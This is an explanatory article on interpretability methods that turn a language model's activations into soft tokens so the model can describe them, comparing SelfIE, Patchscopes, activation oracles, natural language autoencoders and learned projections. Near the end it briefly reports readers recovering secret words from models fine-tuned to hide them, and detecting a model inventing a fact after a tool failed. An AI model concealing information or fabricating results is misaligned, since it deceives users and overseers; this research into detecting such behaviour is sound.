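# Projecting a language model's activations into its input embeddings so that it can describe them

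## What feeding an activation back into a model involves

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate lists are called activations. They hold information about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. One way to find out what an activation contains is to have the model describe it. Researchers copy the activation from one run, pass it through a small learned map, and place the result in a new prompt where a word would normally go. The prompt includes a question about what this "word" means, and the model writes an answer. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained such maps without changing the model.

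### Tokens, layers and soft prompts

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row is its input embedding. Pepper and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta in which $d$ is 4,096.

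From then on each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the input embedding. Every layer reads it and adds to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. An activation, written $h_i^\ell$, is the running vector at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a second matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each possible next token. Because attention doesn't bring in information from later positions, only the vector at the last position can contain information from the whole prompt.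 Researchers who want a single vector for a prompt usually take it from there.

In ordinary use every input embedding comes from the table, but the first layer accepts any vector of the right size. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used this in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put a few vectors in front of the embedded text, froze the weights of a T5 model, and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent until the model performed a given task. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers, and even a single vector gave strong results. These learned vectors are called soft prompts, and they don't match any word in the vocabulary. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes one that made Google's Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. The nearest vocabulary entries were "London" and words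 in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, and none of them were close.

A soft token is a vector given to a model in place of a token's embedding. Lester and colleagues learned their soft tokens directly, one set per task. Here the soft token is computed from an activation, so it varies with the activation, and training sets only the map that produces it. This map is called the projection, or in many papers the adapter.

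### One activation, step by step

Pepper and colleagues give Llama the prompt "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network." They take the activation from layer 19 of 32, at the last token position. Because chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens, the last token is a double line break just before the model would start its reply, not the prompt's full stop.

The recipe next subtracts the average activation over many prompts of the same "Tell me about" form, which removes what those prompts have in common, and rescales the remainder to length one. An injection scale can then make the vector longer or shorter. The projection, in this case a learned matrix plus a learned bias vector, turns the result into another 4,096 numbers, which are the soft token.

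The second prompt contains a placeholder token. The user's message reads *What is the meaning of "[placeholder]"?* and the model's reply is prefilled with *The meaning of "[placeholder]" is* followed by an opening quotation mark. The ordinary words get their embeddings from the table, while the soft token replaces the placeholder's embedding. The model then generates text until it closes the quotation. The soft token is this second run's only source of information about the original sentence.

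Pepper and colleagues sampled five answers, with some randomness allowed, and read them as agreeing on the concept, which they nearly do. One answer was "backpropagation in neural network training", which uses the standard name for what the prompt describes, though that name never appears in the prompt. Three of the five begin with "automatic differentiation", a broader technique, and one of those three doesn't mention backpropagation and adds "computational science", which isn't in the prompt.

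The vector in this example, an activation minus an average, is a contrastive vector. Pepper and colleagues built 49,637 of these vectors from the titles of Wikipedia articles, paired each with several short descriptions of its topic, and trained the projection on those pairs. The training data did not include the prompt about gradients, though it has the same form.

The other source of vectors was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as code that defines event handlers. A language model usually generates a feature's description from texts in which the feature is active, so SAEs also supply vectors paired with descriptions.

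In the methods described so far, the same model produces the activation (as the subject) and writes the description (as the reader). Some methods also alter the reader, usually with LoRA. This efficient form of fine-tuning keeps the original weight matrices and trains only small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a LoRA on the reader together with the projection, and its reader can be a different model from the subject.

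### Why the activation needs a map

An activation from layer 19 and an input embedding both have 4,096 numbers, because every layer adds its output to the same running vector. An activation therefore fits into the placeholder's slot without any map, and two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, showed that a model will sometimes describe it correctly. But vectors with the same number of dimensions can still come from different distributions. During training, the first layer received only rows of the embedding table. An activation from layer 19 is one such row plus everything the layers so far have added, most of which concerns the context rather than the token.

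The most obvious mismatch between an activation and an input embedding is length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer in many models, so a vector from a middle layer tends to be far too long for the input layer. Rescaling the vector is easy but does not solve much of the problem. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an attempt to translate activations from one model into another. The translated vectors had an average length of about 0.85, compared with about 68.7 for the receiving model's own, and performance stayed far below normal even after they were rescaled. Moving vectors between two models is presumably harder than moving them between two layers of one, so this result is only suggestive. *Language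 Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing natural activations with artificial vectors of the same length inside one model. Later layers stretch the two kinds quite differently at first, and the artificial ones only gradually come to behave like natural ones. This partial recovery may be why injecting raw activations works at all.

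A direction that stands for "French" at layer 19 may not stand for "French" at layer 0. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the directions that vary, and those that vary together, change steadily with depth. They call this representational drift.

Pepper and colleagues' measurements suggest that the map needs something milder than the full change of coordinates one would expect on this account. They trained several maps on the Wikipedia vectors and measured the loss on held-out topics, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens of a correct description. The percentages below are that loss converted into the probability of a typical token.

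| What happens to the vector | Loss | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.86 | 2% |
| One learned number rescales it | 3.52 | 3% |
| One learned number rescales it, and the map adds one fixed learned vector | 1.37 | 26% |
| A full learned matrix transforms it, and the map adds one fixed learned vector | 1.16 | 31% |

Most of the gain comes from the fixed vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount without reorienting any of them. Some of that gain doesn't come from translating the activation, because a fixed vector can also push the model towards the right kind of answer, here a short encyclopedic phrase, whatever the activation holds. So a map clearly helps, but a lower loss alone does not show that the model has become better at reading the activation.

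A model may also be unable to describe a vector that has the right effect on it. The soft prompt for conciseness in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* closed 97% of the gap to the behaviour that a written instruction produces, but when Gemma was asked what the soft prompt meant, its answers included "Rewrite." When a soft prompt was trained the same way to fill the blank in phrases such as "Be ___.", the model's top answer was "Be concise." It seems to matter that the vector takes the place of a meaningful word, as it does in a prompt of the form *What is the meaning of "[placeholder]"?*

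### How this differs from a probe and from the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property the researcher chose beforehand. A probe for "this text is about machine learning" would return yes or no for the gradients prompt. It could return "backpropagation" only if someone had included that as a label. Projecting the activation into a prompt removes the need for a list of labels, so the answer can be anything the model can write.

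That freedom distinguishes the projection method from probes more than accuracy does. Pepper and colleagues compared the two on statements that depend on an unstated intermediate name. For example, a statement about the city where the author of *The Republic* was born depends on the name Plato. To allow this comparison, they trained probes to output a point in a space of text meanings, then chose the nearest name from a fixed set. The projection method recovered the name in 73% of cases at its best layer, compared with 67% for the best probe.

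The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it directly, as though the remaining layers had nothing to add:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the normalisation before it. The output is a ranking of single tokens. On the gradients prompt, it would rank candidates for the first token of Llama's reply, and that token may have little to do with the topic.

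Drift also causes problems for the logit lens. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. To correct for this, their tuned lens applies a learned matrix and bias, separate for each layer, before the unembedding. Lombardo and colleagues trained lenses of this type on two models with 32 billion parameters. From the first layer on, the tuned lens ranked the model's final choice of token first about 20% of the time, while the logit lens rarely did so until the last layers, which shows that early layers held information about that token in a form the unembedding could not use directly.

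A tuned lens and a projection can have the same mathematical form, but the lens maps the activation to the model's output layer, while the projection maps it to the input embeddings. The lens therefore gives a prediction for only one token. With the projection, all the layers process the activation again, and the model can write a whole phrase. The projection is trained on descriptions that someone else wrote, whereas the lens is trained only to reproduce the model's own final prediction. This gives the lens an advantage, because its training does little to make it pick up information the model does not use.

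### Two questions about any description

A user has to check both whether the description matches the vector and whether the vector reflects what the model is computing, because establishing one does not establish the other.

A reader model writes fluent English whether or not the soft token gives it usable information, so fluency is no evidence that a description matches the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two possible failures with a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on 9 March 2002 with Carl Reiner as host. A description might say only that an award ceremony took place, which is true but nearly useless, or it might give the wrong date and host. The second failure, usually called confabulation, is more dangerous because the added detail makes it look like a better answer.

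Even a description that matches may reveal little about the model's computation, because an activation also carries traces of the text that produced it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to such methods, because a reader trained to predict nearby tokens can answer by rewriting the text that the subject model was processing. An activation can also contain information that doesn't affect anything the model does later. Belrose and colleagues make this point about probes, which can learn to rely on features unrelated to the model's performance, and they argue for experiments that change the activation and measure the effect on the output. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* accordingly describes its outputs as a readout of what is recoverable, not as a causal explanation. A description of an SAE feature reveals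 even less about the computation, because a feature is a fixed direction, and a correct label for it doesn't show whether the model is using it on a particular prompt.

The match is reasonably good in the backpropagation example. But the example is weak evidence that the model's answer depended on the activation, because the prompt nearly states the answer. Anyone who knew the subject and saw only the sentence would also have said "backpropagation". The Plato example is stronger evidence because the name appears in neither the prompt nor the model's reply, but testing whether the answer depended on the activation would still require changing the activation.

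## Placing the activation in the prompt and setting its size

SelfIE and Patchscopes, the two methods from 2024, had no learned projection, so the quality of the description depended on the wording of the second prompt, the layer where the vector was inserted and the vector's length. A learned projection reduces the need to tune these by hand, but anyone who trains one still has to choose all three.

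### SelfIE and Patchscopes

A chat model can summarise a passage in its prompt, so Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, put an activation where the passage would go. Their prompt for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat contained five copies of a placeholder, and the reply began "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replaced the layer-3 running vector at all five positions with the activation, whichever layer it came from, and the model continued from there.

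Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so Chen and colleagues hypothesised that the layers share one representation and that a vector can move between them. Belrose and colleagues measured drift between layers, so this is only roughly true, but it held well enough for a simple test. Chen and colleagues took activations from descriptions of a text-based game and asked the model which of two states an object was in. Its answers were right 60% to 80% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. A probe trained on 100 examples was about as accurate as the model.

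A description can also include details that the vector doesn't contain. If the vector stands for Mount Everest, the model may add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction because that is a likely continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word by its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it. A score near zero means that the activation had little effect on the word's probability.

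Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, described the procedure in a general notation. The source is a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a layer $\ell$, which together pick out one activation $h_i^\ell$. The target is a second prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in it, a model $\mathcal{M}^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$. A mapping function $f$ connects the two:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

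The bar marks a vector in the second run, and the arrow means that the mapped activation replaces it. In SelfIE, $f$ leaves the vector unchanged, $\ell^*$ is 3, and the two models are the same. Pepper and colleagues use a trained projection as $f$ and set $\ell^*$ to 0, the embedding layer. The logit lens also fits this scheme if $f$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\ell^*$ is the last layer.

Many of the experiments in *Patchscopes* left the activation unchanged and varied the prompt. In one, the prompt gave Vicuna 13B three examples of a subject followed by its description, and then a placeholder. The activation came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the activation from layer 1 or 2, and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife when given the one from layer 5. It did not describe Diana until it was given the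 activation from layer 6.

Another experiment used prompts such as "The largest city in x", replacing x with the activation for "States" from a sentence about the United States. Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. Across twelve such relations, the method did significantly better than a trained probe on six and significantly worse on one. The comparison favours the method, because it was counted as correct if the right answer appeared for any entry layer, while the probe gave only one answer.

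### The narrow range of working scales

An SAE feature is a direction with no natural length, so anyone who injects one has to choose a length. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) injected features of Google's Gemma 2B and found that this choice mattered a great deal. The explanations contradicted one another when the vector was too short and became generic when it was too long, for example saying that the word refers to something specific. The best length differed from feature to feature.

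Pepper and colleagues report that most vectors work only within a narrow range of scales, and that outside it the model still writes fluent, confident descriptions. One example is a Llama feature that is active on code for handling events. Without a trained projection, the model described it as a small hill at scale 1, as a device that detects and reports events at scale 2, and as a formal gathering at scale 3. The description at scale 2 is the closest, but when the model wrote short texts to match it, only 17% of them activated the feature.

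Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signals for choosing a good scale automatically. The first was the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between the feature and the running vector at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt. A low value suggests that the feature's signal has not reached where the answer starts. The similarity keeps rising as the scale increases, even after the explanations have turned generic, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the scale.

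The second signal was the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible tokens. Entropy often dipped at scales between 30 and 50, and the dip frequently coincided with the best explanation. Combining the two signals narrowed 32 explanations for each feature to the top three. A larger model judged that these three agreed with existing labels about 54% of the time, compared with 51% when it was given all 32. The shortlist therefore agreed with the labels at least as well as the full set, although the labels came from a simple procedure with GPT-3.5 and were often wrong themselves.

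### The prompt and the placeholder

The wording of the prompt affects what kind of information the model gives. Kharlapenko and colleagues mostly asked for the meaning of the word "X", which works badly for features that concern spelling. For example, one feature was active on words starting with "Char", but the model described it as a gift, presumably because of "charity", or as something pleasant or charming. A prompt that told the model to repeat "X" four times worked better for features like this, though not reliably.

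Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned reader models, which they called activation oracles, to answer arbitrary questions about injected activations. Their prompt names the layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder per activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one fixed prompt instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, where one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The first model's prompt contains the vector between two tags and an instruction to explain it in four or five short snippets. Because this model is trained only on this prompt, the exact wording probably matters less than it does for a model that hasn't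 been trained to explain activations.

The choice of placeholder doesn't matter when the soft token replaces its embedding, because nothing of the original token is left. Pepper and colleagues used a reserved token with no meaning as a precaution, but pointed out that this was unnecessary. The choice can matter when the vector is inserted at a later layer. The earlier layers have already processed the placeholder as an ordinary token, and the tokens after it can attend to it in those layers, so the model receives information about the placeholder as well as the activation.

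Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected this kind of contamination in their own results. They injected each activation at the layer it came from, and the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less like them. A commenter on the Kharlapenko post seems to have had the same problem. At high scales, the explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder was the letter X. The commenter shortened the prompt and replaced the X with the token that stands for unreadable text. The results seemed clearer to the commenter, who judged them by eye on only four features.

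### Replacing or adding, and at which layer

Activation oracles keep the placeholder's running vector and add the activation to it. The addition takes place after the second transformer layer, which Karvonen and colleagues call layer 1 because they count from zero. (Their layer 0 is therefore the output of the first transformer layer, not the embeddings.) If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the running vector at the $i$-th placeholder and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the activation, the new running vector is

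$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \|\mathbf{h}_i\| \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The rule scales the activation to length one, then multiplies it by the length of the vector already in place, so the same oracle can take activations from different layers, differences between activations, or SAE features without anyone calibrating a scale for each.

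They first replaced the running vector, as an earlier method called LatentQA does. During training, however, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew before they reached the injection point, by a factor of 20 when it was after the first layer and 100,000 when it was after the second, so they switched to addition. Replacement can still work in other set-ups. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, which they trained in full rather than with LoRA, replaces the activation at layer 0 and gives the vector a constant length.

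The evidence on the entry layer is weaker. With Llama-3.3-70B, training loss was about 10% lower when the activation entered after the second layer rather than the first, and scores on three tests were 1% to 11% higher. With Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training loss did not differ significantly.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest a reason for waiting until after the second layer to inject the activation. The residual stream at the very start has low cosine similarity with the stream at other layers, but from then on the similarity between layers is fairly stable. After the second layer, the residual stream may therefore already be in roughly the same coordinates as an activation from the middle of the model. They report that every Qwen3-8B run with NLA-style injection did significantly worse than the oracle rule, but they ran no formal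 comparison. NLA-style injection also replaces instead of adding, enters at the embeddings, and uses a fixed length, and any of these differences could be responsible. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the NLA recipe with the same Qwen3-8B and got informative descriptions, so the approach can work on that model.

None of these comparisons used a learned projection, so they provide only limited evidence about one. If the first layers use different coordinates, a learned projection can learn to correct for some of the difference, while an oracle without one has to do so in its own weights.

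*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles for Qwen3-8B that take activations from layer 18 and add them at layer 18, halfway through the model, without rescaling them. A vector added at the layer it came from shouldn't need translating. However, only half the layers remain to turn it into words, and the first half has already processed the placeholder. All the oracles in the study use this setting, so it gives no evidence on whether adding activations late is better.

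### Choosing the length

In an NLA, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding after the reader's designers have scaled it to a fixed length $\alpha$:

$$\text{soft token} = \alpha \, \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reader is sensitive to $\alpha$. To choose it, they fine-tuned the reader at a range of scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with randomised ones. With randomised descriptions, the reader can learn the usual style but not which description belongs to which vector. The difference in final loss therefore indicates how much the reader gets from the vector, and they picked the scale where this gap was largest:

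$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_\alpha \left[ L_{\text{random}}(\alpha) - L_{\text{correct}}(\alpha) \right]$$

(The formula in the appendix swaps the two losses, but the wording makes the intended order clear.) The measure takes little compute but is imperfect, because a very long vector also changes the loss before any training. Across several open models, the sweep led to a rule of thumb of setting $\alpha$ to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer, measured over a large body of text.

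This is much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hypothesise that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers whose weights can use it. This is plausible because most current models normalise the running vector before each layer computes its update. A longer vector therefore does not get a correspondingly larger update, and each update changes its direction less.

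To illustrate both rules in two dimensions, suppose the activation is $v = (30, 40)$, with length 50, and the running vector at the placeholder is $h = (4, -3)$, with length 5. These vectors are at right angles, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly so.

- **Oracle rule.** Scaling $v$ to length 5 gives $(3, 4)$, and adding $h$ gives $(7, 1)$. This points 45 degrees away from $v$, so the placeholder and the activation have equal weight.
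- **NLA rule.** Suppose three quarters of the activations at the source layer have a length of 60 or less, so that $\alpha = 60$. The soft token is $(36, 48)$, and nothing of the placeholder remains. If the early layers then add $(4, -3)$, the result is $(40, 45)$, which is only about 5 degrees from $v$. A soft token of length 1 would become $(4.6, -2.2)$ after the same update, about 79 degrees from $v$.

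Both rules discard the original length of $v$. An activation twice as long in the same direction would produce the same soft token, so a description can't reflect how strong the activation was.

The oracle rule also benefits from a longer vector. Bauer and colleagues doubled the injected length, which in the example would give $(10, 5)$ and reduce the angle to 27 degrees. Overall performance barely improved, but the score for avoiding hallucinated details rose from 79% to 85%. They explain that language models tend to weight tokens roughly equally and rarely base a whole answer on one token, so the injected token needs extra emphasis. They did not test this, and the placeholder's smaller share could explain the gain just as well.

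A trained projection makes the choice of length matter less. Pepper and colleagues tried six consecutive injection scales per SAE feature, each about 1.6 times the one before, for a roughly elevenfold range, and counted how many produced an accurate description. In their histograms, more features had accurate descriptions at all six scales with a trained projection than with the untrained method. This standard was lenient, since a description counted as accurate if just one of ten texts written to match it activated the feature. For the event-handling feature, however, the trained descriptions at scales 1, 2 and 3 all mentioned event-handling code, and between 98% and 100% of the matching texts activated it, though the researchers picked this example because it was striking.

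The learned bias may be part of the reason. The injection scale doesn't affect it, so it can push the model towards a suitable kind of answer at any scale. The results still depend somewhat on the scale. The scale with the lowest loss often doesn't give the best descriptions, so Pepper and colleagues generated descriptions at six scales and selected the best.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used no projection for their main results but weakly recommend one for future work. In informal trials, applying a learned affine map before injection improved performance slightly.

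### Several layers or positions at once

A single activation may not contain the information the user wants, so the reader is usually given several, each with its own placeholder. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the activations from the last 50 tokens. Using more positions also exposes more of the text, but the oracle's score with 50 tokens was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text.

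They also tested which layers to use. On their own benchmark, where the original oracle scored 0.244 above chance, taking activations from layer 22 instead of 18 added about 0.025. Using layers 21 to 25 together added about 0.05, but the extra layers lengthen the prompt and slow training. They say a single layer about 65% of the way through the model gives most of the benefit.

Bazzani and Mossing extended NLAs to read many layers at once. They trained their baseline only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on copies of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, the baseline revealed the secret more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24. They therefore trained a reader with 28 slots, one for each layer from 8 to 35 at a single position. The second model still rebuilt only the layer-24 activation,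 because rebuilding more layers brought no benefit. The new reader was better than the baseline at finding those six words and at naming concepts injected at layer 12. They note that the improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising, since the new reader's input includes layers close to the injection. On the other tests, it did about as well as the baseline or better.

To bring in earlier positions, they added a 29th slot that pools them all. If $H_t$ contains the layer-24 activations from every position before $t$, the pooled vector is

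$$z(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\tau \, \hat{q} \, \hat{K}^\top\right) V, \qquad K = H_t W_K^\top, \quad V = H_t W_V^\top$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the current activation scaled to length one, and $\hat{K}$ is $K$ with each row scaled in the same way. Their product measures how similar the current activation is to each earlier one, and the softmax turns these similarities into weights that add up to one. The learned number $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best matches. The slot holds a weighted average of the rows of $V$, which are the earlier activations multiplied by the learned matrix $W_V$. Filling the slot this way helped the reader tell when a book was written, but made little difference on the other tests.

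The simpler alternative was to give the reader activations from 12 consecutive positions. This also helped with dating books, but the descriptions copied more of the text. The longest run of tokens they shared with the text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

Separate slots for every position would be too expensive for a long transcript, so Bazzani and Mossing also averaged activations over a window of $w$ positions:

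$$\bar{h}_\ell^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} \frac{h_\ell(t-j)}{\|h_\ell(t-j)\|}$$

Scaling each activation to length one before averaging stops a few very long vectors from dominating the average. Whether averaging helps depends on how many positions carry the information. The secret words showed up most clearly at the start of the assistant's turn, so widening the window diluted them and steadily reduced recovery. When Qwen invented a fact because a tool was broken, the signs of invention ran through the whole made-up passage, so widening the window helped until it extended beyond the passage. Training on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4 to 256 positions made the reader better at finding secret words and injected concepts in wide windows.

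## Choosing the form of the projection

A projection can have anywhere from a few thousand to more than a billion learned parameters. A larger one can correct more of the mismatch between activations and embeddings, but it can also memorise the training labels, which doesn't help the model describe new vectors. Much of the evidence comes from Pepper and colleagues' comparison of six forms.

### The six forms and their sizes

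Each form multiplies the activation $h$ by a number or a matrix, and most also add a fixed vector.

| Form | Soft token | Learned numbers | With $d$ = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | 0 |
| Scale only | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar affine | $\alpha h + b$ | $d + 1$ | 4,097 |
| Scalar affine plus low rank | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | $d + 1 + 2dr$ | 528,385 at rank 64 |
| Low rank only | $UV^\top h + b$ | $d + 2dr$ | 528,384 at rank 64 |
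| Full-rank affine | $Wh + b$ | $d^2 + d$ | 16,781,312 |

Here $\alpha$ is a single learned number, and the bias $b$ is a learned vector with $d$ entries. $W$ is a full $d \times d$ matrix, and $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices with $d$ rows and $r$ columns. With $d = 4{,}096$ and rank $r = 64$, $U$ and $V$ have 262,144 entries each, which together is about 3% of the size of $W$.

A scalar affine projection can't turn one direction into another. For any two activations,

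$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha (h_1 - h_2)$$

The bias cancels when one soft token is subtracted from another, so the soft tokens have the same arrangement as the activations, only scaled and shifted. This projection therefore can't correct any drift in directions between layer 19 and the input embeddings.

A low-rank term can correct some of it. $V^\top h$ measures the activation along $r$ directions, and $U$ uses the resulting $r$ numbers to combine $r$ other directions. If the projection also includes $\alpha h$, everything else about the activation still reaches the model unchanged. Without $\alpha h$, the model receives only those $r$ numbers about the activation.

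A full matrix can reproduce any of the smaller forms, because $\alpha I + UV^\top$ (with $I$ the identity matrix) is itself a $d \times d$ matrix. So when a full matrix does worse than a smaller form on held-out vectors, the cause must be in the training.

### What the comparison found

Pepper and colleagues ran the comparison on two kinds of vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The first kind was features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, with one automatically written label per feature. The second was the Wikipedia topic vectors. These are the losses on held-out vectors:

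| Form | SAE features | Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| Scale only | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| Scalar affine | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 4 | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Scalar affine plus rank 256 | 1.622 | 1.195 |
| Low rank only, rank 4 | 2.002 | 1.811 |
| Low rank only, rank 64 | 1.646 | 1.247 |
| Full-rank affine | 1.743 | 1.160 |

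On the SAE features, increasing the rank of the low-rank term helps up to rank 64 but not beyond. The full matrix does worse than the low-rank additions, even though its training loss fell to 0.64. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 53% for a typical token of a training label, compared with 17% for a typical token of a held-out label. On the Wikipedia topics, the full matrix does best.

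The $\alpha h$ term matters most when the rank is small. Including it lowers the loss on SAE features by 0.31 at rank 4 but by only 0.03 at rank 64. Pepper and colleagues explain that a low-rank projection on its own discards most directions. But the small difference at rank 64 means that 64 measurements of $h$ are nearly enough to predict the labels, perhaps because many labels are vague. In another SAE they used, 51 features shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet".

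### How much of the gain comes from the bias

Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the improvement to the bias. On the SAE features, the best projection lowers the loss by 3.215, from 4.834 to 1.619. Adding a bias to the scale-only projection, which makes it scalar affine, lowers the loss by 2.756, from 4.543 to 1.787. This is 85.7% of the best projection's improvement.

The same calculation gives 80% for the Wikipedia topics, and 96% and almost 100% for two SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. So the bias accounts for most of the gain in every case, though the exact share depends on the data.

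It is less clear what the share means, because a constant vector can lower the loss just by favouring the right kind of answer. For example, each training label ends with a closing quotation mark and a marker that ends the reply, and the bias can make the model more likely to produce these at the right point. (Read alone, the bias yields a generic description of the kind used in training.)

Training a projection with only a bias, $f(h) = b$, would test this, because it ignores the activation. If its loss were close to 1.79, nearly all the gain from adding the bias would be due to format. Pepper and colleagues' tables don't include such a run. The 85% is the gain from adding a bias to a scaled activation, not from using a bias alone.

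The closest substitute in their results is the low-rank projection at rank 4. It gives the model only four numbers about each SAE feature, yet achieves 88% of the best projection's gain. Four numbers can separate broad kinds of features, such as code from prose, but probably not much more. This suggests that a large part of the gain comes from format.

The descriptions show that the projection does more than set the format. Pepper and colleagues checked whether a description of a held-out Wikipedia vector was closer in meaning to the right topic than to any of about 50,000 others. It was in 79% of cases with a scalar affine projection, compared with 1% for untrained injection. The bias is the same for every input, so the information about the topic must come from $\alpha h$. Six injection scales were available for the untrained method, so a badly chosen vector length is unlikely to explain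 its failure. The bias therefore seems to make the activation usable as well as setting the format. The loss reflects the format more strongly because it averages over every token of the label, and many of those tokens have little to do with the topic.

### Why a full matrix suits topics but not SAE features

On the SAE features, the full matrix had a higher held-out loss than scalar affine plus low rank after just one pass through the training data (1.691 against 1.661), so stopping early wouldn't have closed the gap. The smaller projection kept improving until the third pass, while the full matrix got worse. Reshuffling the data between passes made no real difference.

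Pepper and colleagues call this overfitting catastrophic, which is a fair description of the gap between training and held-out loss. But the overfitted matrix still had a slightly lower held-out loss (1.743) than the scalar affine projection (1.787). The stronger reasons to choose scalar affine are the quality of its descriptions and how well it transfers to another kind of vector.

They attribute the difference between the datasets to intrinsic dimension, the number of directions along which the vectors substantially vary. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. About 200 directions account for over 90% of the variance in the Wikipedia topic vectors, while the SAE features vary along nearly all 4,096. This is roughly what one would expect, since the topic vectors all come from one form of prompt, whereas an SAE needs directions that can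 reconstruct any activation.

The number of independent directions among the input vectors limits how much a matrix can memorise. An affine map on a 4,096-dimensional space can send any 4,097 affinely independent vectors to any targets. With tens of thousands of SAE features it can't match every target exactly, but it doesn't need to, because many different soft tokens would produce the same label. The matrix can therefore act somewhat like a lookup table. If the vectors lie in a 200-dimensional subspace, however, only the part of the matrix that acts on this subspace matters. That part has 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 parameters, about 5% of the full matrix and not far above the 528,385 in the form that did best on SAE features.

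The datasets also differ in the number of labels per vector, about 17 for a topic and one for a feature. Pepper and colleagues ran two controls to test whether this difference explained the overfitting. They first trained a full matrix on the topics with only the article title as the label. A gap opened between training and held-out loss, but the held-out loss kept falling until the end of training. They then added five paraphrases to the label of each feature in another SAE, from the company Goodfire. The full matrix still overfitted, and its held-out loss was lowest 36% of the way through the first pass. Because each vector had six labels, it had appeared about twice by then.

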